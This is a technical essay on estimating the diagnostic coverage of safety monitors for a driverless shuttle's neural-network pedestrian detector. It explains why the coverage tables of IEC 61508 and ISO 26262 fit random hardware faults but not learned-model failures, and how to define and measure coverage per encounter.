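# Estimating the diagnostic coverage of safety monitors over unspecified machine-learning failures

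## What diagnostic coverage is and why machine-learning failures make it hard to state

Diagnostic coverage is the fraction of dangerous failures that a monitor or diagnostic test detects. The term belongs to functional safety, the branch of engineering that covers control systems that must work correctly to keep people from injury, such as the emergency stop on a press or the brake controller in a car. If a test detects a dangerous failure in time, the system can move to a safe state. An undetected failure is still there when people depend on the failed part. Two families of standards shape how engineers determine this fraction: IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and ISO 26262, which adapts its approach to road vehicles.

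For hardware, calculating diagnostic coverage starts from a list of the ways the parts can fail. A component trained on data, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images, has no such list, and nobody knows how to write a complete one. Developers still put monitors beside these components, and a safety assessor will still ask what share of the dangerous failures the monitor detects.

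### A shuttle, a person detector and a monitor

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries passengers at low speed through a town centre. A neural network marks every person in each image from the shuttle's forward-facing camera, and the shuttle slows, steers or stops according to those marks. The network is the monitored model, the learned component whose failures matter here. A second component, the monitor, checks the network's inputs, internal state, outputs or effects while the shuttle is driving, and can stop the vehicle. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes such monitors as components that check for violations of specific safety properties and trigger corrective action. It adds that a monitor should be simple, since it has to be highly reliable itself.

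The network can miss a person, mark one who is not there, or put the mark in the wrong place. Only hazardous failures count, meaning behaviour of the monitored model that would lead to a hazard if nothing intervened. Whether an error is hazardous can depend on where the shuttle is and how fast it is moving. Missing a person who steps off the kerb four metres ahead of the moving shuttle is a hazardous failure, but missing the same person behind a railing while the shuttle stands at its stop is not. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and others on a learned obstacle detector whose errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

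### The classical calculation

IEC (1997), in a draft of the first edition of IEC 61508's vocabulary, defined diagnostic coverage as the fractional decrease in the probability of dangerous hardware failure that automatic diagnostic tests bring about. As a formula:

coverage = detected dangerous failure rate ÷ total dangerous failure rate

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates*, using wording from IEC 61508, defines a failure as dangerous if it could put the safety system in a dangerous state or leave it unable to do its job. Safe failures are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator of diagnostic coverage. ISO 26262 defines diagnostic coverage in nearly the same way, as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*. Both definitions of coverage include the word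 "hardware".

Suppose the circuit board that runs the shuttle's network has three dangerous failure modes, with these invented but plausible figures:

| Failure mode | Failures per billion hours | Share detected | Detected failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 100 | 99% | 99 |
| Stalled processor | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Drifting clock | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 160 | | 144 |

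Coverage is 144/160, or 90%. This figure weights each mode's detection percentage by the mode's rate, so the mode that no test detects lowers coverage only slightly because it is rare. An unweighted average of the three percentages would be 63%.

Now suppose the board has a fourth dangerous mode that the analysts never thought of, with a rate of 40 per billion hours, and that no test detects it. The board's true coverage was always 144/200, or 72%. The true rate of undetected dangerous failures is 56 per billion hours, three and a half times the 16 the analysts believed, so the change in coverage understates their error.

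The same arithmetic works in general. Let *u* be the unlisted modes' share of the total dangerous failure rate, and *d* the fraction of unlisted failures that the tests happen to detect anyway. Then:

true coverage = (1 − *u*) × listed coverage + *u* × *d*

In the example, *u* is 40/200, or 20%. The board's diagnostic coverage is 72% if *d* is zero and 92% if *d* is one. An analyst who knows *u* but not *d* can at least give that range. Without *u* as well, the analyst has a coverage figure only for the listed failures and can say very little about the board's overall coverage.

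Hardware engineers accept this because they have good reason to think *u* is small. They usually use failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, which records how each component in a design can fail, how often, with what effect, and how likely the diagnostics are to detect the failure. The failure rates come from databases calibrated against failures in the field. Where engineers lack such detail, they can use the standards' tabulated ratings of 60, 90 or 99% for common diagnostic techniques.

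Early analyses using this method also had missing rows. They left out mechanical parts because there was no database of their failure rates, and the functional safety firm exida began to build one only in 2003. The remedy was obvious, though, because anyone could look at the product and count the springs and valves. The list of failure modes is often short, too. SEW-Eurodrive's *Diagnostic coverage (DC)*, a page from a drive manufacturer's manual, reduces many possible brake faults to a few patterns. These include a brake that stays applied, which is safe, and a brake that stays open, which is dangerous, and a brake test detects both.

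### Failures in which nothing breaks

The failures in the table are random hardware failures, which come from physical degradation or disturbance of hardware and can be assigned a rate per hour. Nobody can predict when one will happen, but as IADC's *Random Failure* explains, the rate may be predictable, and that is enough to calculate probabilities. Like any other software, the shuttle's network is exposed to these failures because it runs on a chip. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, refers readers to the existing hardware fault models in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for these failures. The classical calculation therefore still applies to the board, but it leaves out most of what can go wrong with the network.

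A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design, data or training, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. If the people who labelled the shuttle's training images had been told to skip anyone sitting down, the network would tend to miss wheelchair users on every shuttle in the fleet, and replacing a circuit board would not fix this. Under the IEC 61508 definition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards document adopts, only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or something similar can eliminate such a failure.

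Some hazards arise without any fault in the usual sense. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, covers these hazards and names machine learning as a technology to which they are particularly relevant. A functional insufficiency is a limit of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance in the operating environment that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor perception accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. For the shuttle, the insufficiency might be the network's weakness at low contrast, and the triggering condition might be low sun behind a person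 in a dark coat.

ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. It separates the two because ISO 26262 addresses departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, whereas with functional insufficiencies the intended function itself may be unsafe. The wheelchair users may have gone missing through faulty labelling or through a specification that never mentioned them, but the difference hardly matters for coverage. In either case, the failure has no inherent rate per hour, because its frequency depends on how often the conditions for it arise in the world.

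Monitors have insufficiencies too. ISO describes a highway driving assistant with a camera that watches for an inattentive driver. Harm requires one triggering condition that makes the assistant steer wrongly, another that makes the driver camera fail, and an inattentive driver, all at the same time. Needing all three makes harm less likely. But on the shuttle, a monitor that shares the detector's camera may also fail in low sun, so a single condition could defeat both. The monitor's coverage could then fall from nearly complete at noon to almost zero at sunset.

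### Why nobody can complete the list

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, building a fault model requires a description of the system and its elements. The analyst identifies the failure modes of each element, and applying the model to all the elements ensures completeness at the chosen level of abstraction. For a neural network, this method fails at the first step. The network's elements are numerical weights, perhaps millions of them, but no single weight is responsible for detecting wheelchair users, and the network can miss one even when every weight is exactly as training left it.

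Listing the network's wrong outputs instead, as with the brake, does not make it possible to calculate coverage. The list would be short and close to complete (person missed, person misplaced, person marked too late), but "person missed" has no stable rate and no single chance of detection. A monitor that compares images with the training data may detect most misses in fog but hardly any misses of people in wheelchairs on a clear day. The row would have to be split by cause, and nobody can list all the causes.

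Diagnostic coverage is hard to state for machine learning partly because the specification is missing. Conventional software has written requirements, and a failure is a departure from one of them. In machine learning, the training data and the loss function, which scores the model's errors during training, take the place of those requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards document gives the example of a goal to detect all pedestrians on the road. It is hard to define every case that the word "pedestrian" has to include, such as a person in a wheelchair. As a partial answer, the same passage points to existing standards for protective equipment, such as IEC 61496, which break person detection down into functions that engineers can trace. For instance, they may require that a certain number of pixels or measurement samples return a value within a set tolerance. Such requirements specify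 what the sensor must resolve but don't define what people look like.

The environment is open as well. Ferreira and colleagues sort the inputs that threaten a perception model into several kinds:

- ordinary errors on data like the training data;
- novel objects, such as a dog on the road when the model has no class for dogs;
- changed conditions, from sensor noise to snow;
- familiar objects in unfamiliar form, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when training took place in summer, or an overturned truck;
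- deliberate attacks, such as lines that someone has painted on the road to imitate lane markings.

These headings are useful for planning tests, but each covers an unlimited number of cases and none comes with a frequency. The frequencies also change with the seasons, sensors and streets.

The deepest difference from hardware is that a network's failures depend on its inputs. A memory chip has roughly the same failure rate in any product that operates under similar stress. But if the operator moves the shuttle from a business park to a street with a primary school, the rate of hazardous failures may be quite different even though the software is identical. Repairs don't reliably shorten the list of failures either, because training data that developers add to address one risk can affect the measures already in place against others, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards document.

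ISO 21448 accounts for this ignorance by sorting scenarios into four areas, based on whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Known hazardous scenarios are those developers have identified and can test, design against or exclude from operation. Unknown hazardous scenarios contain triggering conditions that nobody has identified yet, and the standard has a separate clause on evaluating their residual risk. BSI's *Driving safety forward* summarises validation as partly intended to exercise enough of the operating environment to discover them. In the worked example, the known scenarios are the three rows of the table and the unknown ones are the row of 40. Discovering that row lowered the coverage from 90% to 72%, so a team that searches harder for unknown scenarios may well report lower coverage than a team that has stopped looking.

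### What a monitor can watch

The fall to 72% assumed that the monitor detects none of the unlisted failures. This assumption is cautious, and it is wrong for some monitors, because a monitor can detect a failure whose cause nobody listed. How much this raises coverage depends on what the monitor observes.

Some monitors examine the inputs. One method trains a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, then flags any image it rebuilds badly as unfamiliar. Simpler signal processing can find water droplets on the lens or abnormal lighting. Ferreira and colleagues rate the simpler techniques as good at detecting sensor defects and changes in weather, but poor at detecting subtler novelties. Input monitors of this kind also work independently of the person detector, so they have little means of telling which familiar images it gets wrong. An out-of-distribution input, meaning one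 unlike the training data, may cause no error, and many errors happen on inputs that look ordinary.

Other monitors read the network's internal activations, the values that its hidden layers compute. Such a monitor can record which neurons switch on during training and raise an alarm when a new image produces an unfamiliar pattern. This ties the check to the model driving the shuttle. Researchers have not agreed on which layers to read, and the best choice varies between datasets.

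The outputs are easier to access. The most basic check rejects detections with low confidence scores. However, a neural network can be wrong with high confidence, and a person it fails to detect has no score to check.

A monitor can also check whether the network's output is physically plausible. If the network marks a person in ten successive images and nobody in the eleventh, the monitor can flag an error, because people do not vanish between images. If a laser scanner finds a solid object two metres ahead where the network has marked nothing, the monitor can stop the shuttle. Such a check works the same way whether a flipped bit, low sun or a wheelchair caused the miss, so it has the best prospect of detecting failures that nobody foresaw. However, it can also cause unnecessary stops. Ferreira and colleagues discuss an emergency braking system whose laser cannot distinguish pedestrians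 from moving vehicles, and judge that stopping for every object the laser senses would be too conservative.

Published results do not establish how much of *d* any of these monitors delivers. Ferreira and colleagues found that evaluation methods differ from paper to paper and that experiments conflict. An earlier study by Ferreira and others got unsatisfactory results from several techniques that had done well in their original papers. Timing also matters because a moving vehicle cannot stop instantly. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards document, a monitor of a dynamic system should decide while a safe state is still within reach. If the shuttle needs four metres to stop and the alarm comes when the person is two metres away, the shuttle will hit the person even though the monitor detected the failure.

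## Deciding whether the coverage tables of IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 apply

Experiments have not produced an agreed coverage figure for any of these monitors, so an engineer may look for one that is already published. ISO 26262-5, the hardware part of the automotive standard, has a table of diagnostic techniques for sensors. It lists the "sensor rationality check", which compares different kinds of sensor, with a coverage rating of medium, or 90%. The shuttle's monitor seems similar because it compares a camera-based network with a laser scanner. If that rating applied, the developers could record 90% in the safety file without further analysis.

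Whether they may do so depends on what the 90% is a percentage of.

### How the tables work

IEC 61508-2 lists its diagnostic coverage ratings in Annex A, and ISO 26262-5 lists its own in Annex D. Each table is for one kind of hardware, such as memory, clocks or power supplies, and rates techniques for testing it as low, medium or high, meaning 60%, 90% or 99% coverage. IEC 61508-2 describes the rating as the maximum coverage considered achievable, while ISO 26262-5 describes it as typical. Neither standard guarantees that a particular product reaches the figure, and an engineer who claims it has to justify it for that design.

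A parity bit, for example, is an extra bit stored with each word of memory that records whether the number of ones in the word is odd or even. The parity check detects a fault that flips one bit but misses a fault that flips two, because the parity then matches again. Both standards rate the diagnostic coverage of this technique as low. Keeping two copies of the memory and comparing them is rated high, because few faults corrupt both copies in the same way.

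The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2, which is still in force, has a separate table that lists the faults an analyst must assume for each rating. For working memory, a low claim need only consider data and address lines stuck at one value. A medium claim adds open circuits, short circuits between lines, and bits flipped by radiation. A high claim adds memory cells that disturb one another and addressing errors that reach the wrong cell or several cells at once. So 99% means 99% of the faults on the longest of these lists, and the percentage is incomplete without the list.

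The rationality check in ISO 26262-5 is also meant to detect a list of specific failures, in which a sensor drifts, acquires an offset or sticks at one value while its readings stay within the normal range. For instance, an engine controller can estimate air flow from the throttle position and compare the estimate with the air flow sensor's reading. If the two disagree, one of the sensors has probably failed.

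### From ratings to the integrity metrics

The ratings matter because they limit what a manufacturer may claim about a whole design. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding. One limit on the level is the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

safe failure fraction = (safe failure rate + detected dangerous failure rate) ÷ total failure rate

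The shuttle's circuit board had 160 dangerous failures per billion hours, of which its tests detected 144. The 99% for memory and the 90% for the processor could both have come from the tables. If the board also has 240 safe failures per billion hours, its safe failure fraction is (240 + 144) / 400, or 96%. For a complex element with no redundant partner, IEC 61508-2 requires a safe failure fraction of at least 60% for SIL 1, 90% for SIL 2 and 99% for SIL 3, so the board could support a claim of SIL 2.

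If the designers replace the memory test with a parity bit, the memory rating falls from 99% to 60% and the tests detect 105 dangerous failures instead of 144. The safe failure fraction falls to 86%, which limits the board to SIL 1. The unlisted failure mode from the earlier example, with a rate of 40, would have had nearly the same effect, lowering the fraction to 384/440, or 87%.

ISO 26262 uses the single-point fault metric for a similar purpose. It separates single-point faults, which no safety mechanism addresses, from residual faults, which slip past a mechanism that addresses most faults of their kind:

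single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point fault rate + residual fault rate) ÷ total failure rate of the safety-related hardware

The drifting clock contributes 10 as a single-point fault, and the memory and processor contribute 1 and 5 as residual faults. If the board were all the hardware behind one safety goal, the metric would be 1 − 16/400, again 96%. The automotive standard grades risk from ASIL A to ASIL D, the highest, and its targets for this metric are 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. The board therefore meets the target for ASIL B but not those for ASIL C and ASIL D.

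Both metrics rise with the number of harmless failures. If the board's safe failures doubled to 480, both figures would rise to 97.5% and the board would meet the ASIL C target, although its tests would detect nothing more than before. Hardware engineers have long known about this weakness, and the physics of the parts limits how far anyone can exploit it. Applying the formula to a neural network's errors makes the weakness much worse. A person detector may make thousands of harmless errors for each hazardous one, and making more of them would improve its score.

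### Systematic failures and software have no percentages

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 Part 2 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified" (IEC, 2025). It still allows a manufacturer to claim the target failure rate for a safety function if the design has met all of the standard's requirements. The claim depends on the quality of the work, not on a measurement of how often the design fails.

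The draft's Annex A is divided the same way. Thirteen tables cover hardware, from electrical components and processing units to sensors and actuators. Four more cover measures to control systematic failures, and the last one grades the measures' effectiveness. In the 2010 edition, these grades are also words such as "low" and "high", so they are easy to misread. A high grade for a measure against operator error means that somebody has applied the measure thoroughly, not that it detects 99% of operator errors.

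The same logic applies to software. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, went through every software process requirement in ISO 26262-6. They summarise its approach as the principle that adequate rigour in development can reduce the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. This principle does not involve measuring error rates. They count 83 methods in the standard, six of them for detecting errors at run time. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL.

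One of the six is the plausibility check, which ISO 26262-6 highly recommends at ASIL D. The same few lines of code comparing two sensors may count as a sensor rationality check under Part 5, with a rating of 90%, and as a plausibility check under Part 6, with no percentage. The 90% applies to detecting broken sensors, which have a failure rate, whereas the Part 6 check is for detecting software mistakes, which do not have one.

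Even the recommendations fit machine learning badly. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the recommended verification and testing methods an engineer could still use in two cases, counting highly recommended methods twice. Without a specification, about half of each kind remained usable. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, 97% of the testing methods remained usable but only 26% of the verification methods, which include reading through the design. The shuttle's network lacks a specification and cannot be interpreted. These scores are based on the number of applicable methods and do not measure how much safety is lost, but they show that a developer cannot simply replace the hardware tables with the software ones.

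### Can a missed pedestrian count as a hardware failure?

*Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), which combines a literature review with workshops in the automotive industry, asks whether a deep network's misclassifications can be treated as hardware failures from a safety perspective and, if so, whether the hardware target values in ISO 26262 apply. The paper leaves both questions open, though its workshops supported the view that ISO 26262, as it then stood, did not apply to autonomous systems that rely on such networks.

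The case against using the tables is that each coverage figure applies only to certain faults. The rationality check's 90% is the share of drifts, offsets and stuck readings that it detects. When the shuttle's network misses a woman in a wheelchair, the camera may be working perfectly, so the miss is not one of the faults behind the 90%. The laser comparison may well detect the miss, but its coverage of such failures could be 99% or 30%, and the table gives no reason to prefer either number.

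The error is serious because of the relative sizes of the two populations. An invented but hardly pessimistic rate for the network is one hazardous failure in every 10,000 hours of driving, which is 100,000 per billion hours, against 160 for the board. If the monitor detects half of the network's failures, the overall coverage is (144 + 50,000) / 100,160, or 50.1%. The board's 90% has almost no influence on the result. If a safety file reported 90% for the shuttle, that figure would apply to only about one hazardous failure in 600.

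*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) concludes that the standard's existing recommendations apply to machine learning. It accepts that machine learning has faults of its own, such as a poor training set or a badly chosen network topology. But it holds that these faults can only make the component give an incorrect output for some input, which is also how most software fails, so the failure analysis is no different.

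This is a reasonable argument about how to organise a failure analysis, and an analyst can write "incorrect output" in the failure column for the network. But it doesn't provide a coverage percentage. If the network fails the way programs fail, the standard should treat it like a program, and for programs the standard gives recommendations rather than percentages, so the coverage tables would not apply.

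A better argument for some use of the hardware approach is that the people, weather and light the network encounters vary unpredictably, even if the network is deterministic. Hazardous failures therefore reach the monitor unpredictably, and the fraction that triggers an alarm is a probability of detection in the ordinary sense. ISO/IEC TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, applies this reasoning to the monitored model itself. It notes that many trained systems are deterministic in use, but recommends describing their performance statistically, with a confidence interval on the maximum error for a given distribution of inputs.

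The argument establishes that coverage exists as a quantity, but not that it is 90% or the same everywhere. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of the misses caused by fog and 20% of the misses of wheelchair users. On a route where fog causes nine misses in ten and the rest are of wheelchair users, its coverage is 87.5%. On a route past a hospital, where the two kinds of miss are equally common, its coverage is 57.5%. The monitor therefore needs a new rating when the shuttle changes route, whereas a parity bit does not. The Bureau of Indian Standards document likewise states that its own statistics hold only if the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system encounters in production.

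Redundancy also helps less when the randomness is in the inputs rather than the parts. IEC 61508-2 allows a higher integrity level for a design with two channels because two boards seldom suffer the same random failure at once. With a second board, the 96% in the example could support SIL 3. But two copies of the same network given the same image will miss the same person, so a designer who used a network's coverage in that table would get credit for a second channel that does nothing to prevent such misses.

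*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the vocabulary of ISO 26262 directly to its monitor, FAME, which checks a learned component against formal specifications at runtime. The paper argues that FAME is a safety mechanism under the standard and that it provides "the necessary diagnostic coverage" by detecting the component's silent failures and triggering the safe state.

The monitor qualifies as a safety mechanism because it has a defined job, engineers can develop and verify it separately, and an assessor can ask how well it performs. That classification requires its coverage to be determined but does not provide a value. A monitor that checks a formal specification detects violations of that specification, so its coverage depends on what proportion of hazardous failures violate it. For example, if the specification requires people to persist from one image to the next, the monitor will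 detect when a marked person disappears but not when the network never marks that person.

A middle position keeps the concept of coverage but measures the figure instead of taking it from the tables. The Bureau of Indian Standards document comes closest to this. Under its guidance on monitors, developers should consider which types of fault a monitor detects, how those faults appear at run time, how different monitors perform on benchmarks, and what intervention follows a detection. The document assigns no percentage to any kind of monitor. It calls for a function that detects people to be verified on a large test database, whose size is determined by the target failure rate and the desired confidence.

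The middle position is less vulnerable to the objections above than the other two. Under it, the hardware lists don't cover missed pedestrians, and detection has a probability. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 provides a precedent by letting hardware manufacturers avoid the safe failure fraction if they have good enough reliability data from the field.

But measuring coverage does not justify using the rest of the hardware method. If tests show that the monitor detects 94% of the network's hazardous failures, it would be wrong to claim SIL 2 because 94% falls in the 90 to 99% band. IEC's committees set those bands for the safe failure fractions of hardware, which normally fails a few hundred times per billion hours. With the network failing hazardously 100,000 times per billion hours, 94% coverage leaves 6,000 of those failures undetected, compared with 16 for the board. A measured coverage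 figure must therefore be reported with the failure rate, and the acceptable value has to come from the risk of the particular application.

### What the new and draft standards admit

The Bureau of Indian Standards document sorts AI technology into three classes, which newer standards have begun to use:

- Class I technology is technology that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards.
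- Class II technology cannot fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III technology cannot meet them, and no known methods fill the gap.

A single product can contain more than one class. The code libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are ordinary software and may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. Which of those two applies depends on whether anyone has found methods that work, so it isn't fixed by the technology. The shuttle's developers could use a well-measured monitor as part of their argument that the network belongs in class II.

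A second scale, the usage level, describes what the technology does. Level A1 covers technology that can make automated decisions in a safety-related system, like the shuttle's network. Level A2 covers uses without such decisions. The document's example is diagnosis, so a monitor that is itself a neural network might belong here. Level C covers technology outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, such as by changing how often the safety system has to act. At level D, separation keeps the technology from affecting the safety function, and the ordinary standards apply whatever the class.

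*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to a real design. Its model predicts how hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic carries out the safety function. The paper assigns the model to level D and argues that faults in the model's input guard or its monitoring do not affect overall safety. An assessor might argue for level C, since operators who act on a prediction could change how often the shutdown system has to act. At either level, the design avoids the problem of coverage for machine learning, because safety depends on the kind of equipment the tables were written for.

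The shuttle could do something similar if its laser scanner stopped the vehicle for every object in its path, regardless of the network's output. Only the scanner's electronics, not the network, would then need a coverage figure. However, the shuttle would often stop unnecessarily.

The third edition of IEC 61508 will specify more clearly than the second which technology inside the safety function it covers. Under the draft scope of Part 1, as published in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no provision for class III software. According to a note, the concept of the safety integrity level (SIL) can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, so the board that runs the shuttle's network could have a SIL even if the network were class III.

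The draft of Part 2 supports the same conclusion, since the first clause of its Annex C is about calculating the coverage and safe failure fraction "of a hardware element". A new clause, 7.4.12, contains requirements for diagnostic functions, and the summary of Part 3 in IEC (2026) refers readers to Part 2 for detailed requirements on software used in diagnostics. Developers who write a monitor in conventional code and present it as a diagnostic should therefore expect to have to meet that clause. It governs how they build the diagnostic, but nothing in the draft's list of tables assigns a rating to a diagnostic that monitors a trained model. The draft of Part 6 (IEC, 2025) adds examples of how to include failures of the diagnostic function itself in the calculated failure probability, which is relevant because the monitor's computer can also fail.

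Part 3 will also contain a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems", which readers could mistake for a reference to machine learning. In the second edition, the phrase means conventional software that engineers adapt to each site with configuration data, such as the track layout for a railway signalling program.

None of these texts was in force at the start of December 2026. IEC (2026) lists Parts 1 and 2 as still in development, and voting on the final text of Part 2 closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then, the 2010 edition applies. Its software part mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

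TS 22440, which BSI describes as the joint work of the international committees on AI and on functional safety, is further from publication. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen paper still described the specification as under development in October. If the third edition of IEC 61508 appears first, it will allow class II software only if developers follow a specification that has not yet been published.

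The specification seems unlikely to supply a new table of percentages. Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the drafting in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a post to a system safety mailing list shortly before a meeting in Sydney. The aim was to bring requirements management, configuration management and solid proof of a concept's validity to an AI audience. This describes a process standard, although the post is one participant's impression and is more than a year old.

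For road vehicles, ISO has published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, which covers three sources of risk in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It includes sections on fault models and on how ISO 26262 applies to AI systems, and a gap analysis of ISO 26262 in Annex C. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) shows how to use the two standards together for a model that estimates a battery's state of charge. The developers first decide which parts of ISO 26262 still apply and which need tailoring, then allocate the AI-related safety requirements to the AI system under ISO/PAS 8800. The battery model needs only those two standards, but the shuttle has a camera and a laser scanner, so ISO 21448 applies to it as well. Under ISO/PAS 8800, an assurance argument supported by evidence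 takes the place of the rating that the hardware tables would have supplied.

The automotive text may change soon. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists February 2026 proposals for ISO/PAS 8800-1, on definitions and concepts, and ISO/PAS 8800-2, on general requirements.

### A rule for deciding

A developer may take a coverage figure from the tables if three conditions hold. The failure must be a random hardware failure. The table must have a row for both the type of hardware and the diagnostic technique. The failure modes that the rating assumes must include the ones that matter in the design. If any condition fails, the developer has to find the figure another way or do without one.

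| Failure on the shuttle | What detects it | May the tables supply the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| A memory cell on the network's board sticks at one value | Parity bit or comparison of two copies | Yes |
| The laser scanner's distance readings drift | Rationality check against a second sensor | Yes, for the listed sensor faults |
| A flipped bit in a network weight makes the network miss a person | Monitor that compares the network's output with the laser | No; inject such faults and measure |
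| A programming error in the braking code | Plausibility check | No; follow the software recommendations |
| The network misses wheelchair users because of its training data | Any monitor | No; measure on relevant failures |
| The network misses a dark coat in low sun | Any monitor | No; measure on relevant failures |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. A flipped bit is a random hardware failure, so a memory test that detects it directly can use its tabulated rating. A monitor that receives only the network's output must instead detect the wrong output that the flipped bit produces, and neither standard tabulates a rating for that.

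The self-test coverage of the monitor's own electronics can similarly be confused with the monitor's coverage of the network. A laser scanner whose self-test is rated at 99% will probably report its own breakdown, but it may still be pointing over the head of a child whom the network has missed. The safety file should therefore give the two figures separately, and only the self-test's coverage can come from a table.

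Sometimes nobody can tell which kind of failure has occurred. A log may record that the network missed a person but not whether a memory error or low sun caused the miss. Unless there is evidence of a hardware fault, the developer should count the miss as one of the network's own failures, which are far more common. Counting doubtful cases as hardware failures would apply the tables' percentages to failures they were not meant to describe.

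## Defining the coverage figure to be estimated

Anyone measuring coverage must first decide what to count. A claim that the monitor detects 94% of the network's hazardous failures could count failures per camera image, per encounter with a pedestrian or per trip, and it could count alarms raised after the shuttle had hit someone as detections. Two teams could therefore test the same monitor correctly on the same recordings and report very different percentages.

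A definition precise enough to measure is:

coverage = P(the monitor detects the failure early enough to prevent harm | a hazardous failure occurs)

The vertical bar means "given that". The probability holds for one version of the monitored model, one monitor setting and one operational profile, which describes how often different conditions occur in real use. All three belong next to the percentage in the safety file, because retraining the network, moving the alarm threshold or changing the route can change the percentage. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, define coverage for a simulated car in almost the same way, as the probability of detecting and mitigating a hazardous situation, given that it arises.

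False alarms fall outside this definition and need a figure of their own.

### What counts as hazardous, and who decides

The easiest method is to compare the network's output with the correct answer and count every error. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, label an image unsafe if the detector misses any person in it. A person counts as found if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Anyone can apply this rule, but it gives the same weight to missing a child at the kerb as to missing a spectator at the far end of a stadium.

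*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates objects that could be involved in a collision from those that could not. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) grades each missed object by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid it. The shuttle's developers could turn such a grade into a yes-or-no label by counting a miss as hazardous if avoiding the person would require braking harder than a set threshold. Terrosi and colleagues use the strictest rule, defining a failure as an action that would end in a crash if nothing intervened, which a simulator can show directly.

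The coverage figure depends heavily on which failures are counted. Suppose the network misses 1,000 people in the test recordings and the monitor raises an alarm for 800 of them. Its coverage over all misses is 80%. If only 50 of those people were in the shuttle's path and the monitor caught 20 of them, its coverage over the misses in the shuttle's path is 40%.

The correct answers are usually unavailable while the vehicle is driving, so Ferreira and colleagues conclude that developers must record all the frames and sensor values and label them afterwards. The labellers should fix the rule for "hazardous" before they see any alarms. If they look at the 30 undetected misses first and decide that ten were harmless, coverage rises from 20/50 (40%) to 20/40 (50%) with no change to the monitor. The labels should also come from a source other than the monitor's own sensor. If the same laser scanner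 is used for both the monitor and the labels, a person it fails to register is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage is overestimated.

### Image, encounter or trip

Suppose the shuttle travels at 4 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. It covers 0.8 metres during the delay and 3.2 metres while braking, so it needs 4 metres to stop. A person steps out 6 metres ahead and the network misses them. At ten images per second, five images arrive before the shuttle is 4 metres from the person, and ten more before it reaches them.

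Now compare three monitors, each of which rejects two thirds of the images in which the network misses someone:

- Monitor A rejects two images in every three throughout each encounter. It always raises an alarm within the first five images, so it detects every failure in time.
- Monitor B rejects all the images in two encounters out of three and none in the remaining one. It detects 67% of the failures in time.
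- Monitor C rejects the last ten images of every encounter. It detects none of them in time.

Coverage per image is 67% for all three, while coverage per encounter is 100%, 67% and 0%. For the shuttle, the encounter is the better unit because a person can be hit once per encounter, not once per image. Successive images are also nearly identical, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand encounters.

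A whole trip is a workable unit if it ends at the first crash, as in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations. Otherwise, one trip can contain both a failure the monitor caught and another it missed.

### The deadline, and whether the intervention works

Many researchers use a fixed deadline because it is simple. *EvoEye* (2026), which describes a monitor for driving systems, labels a scene unsafe if a collision follows within a set number of seconds. It notes that the deadline does not guarantee enough time to intervene. Terrosi and colleagues chose two seconds, based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, its reaction time and its braking distance.

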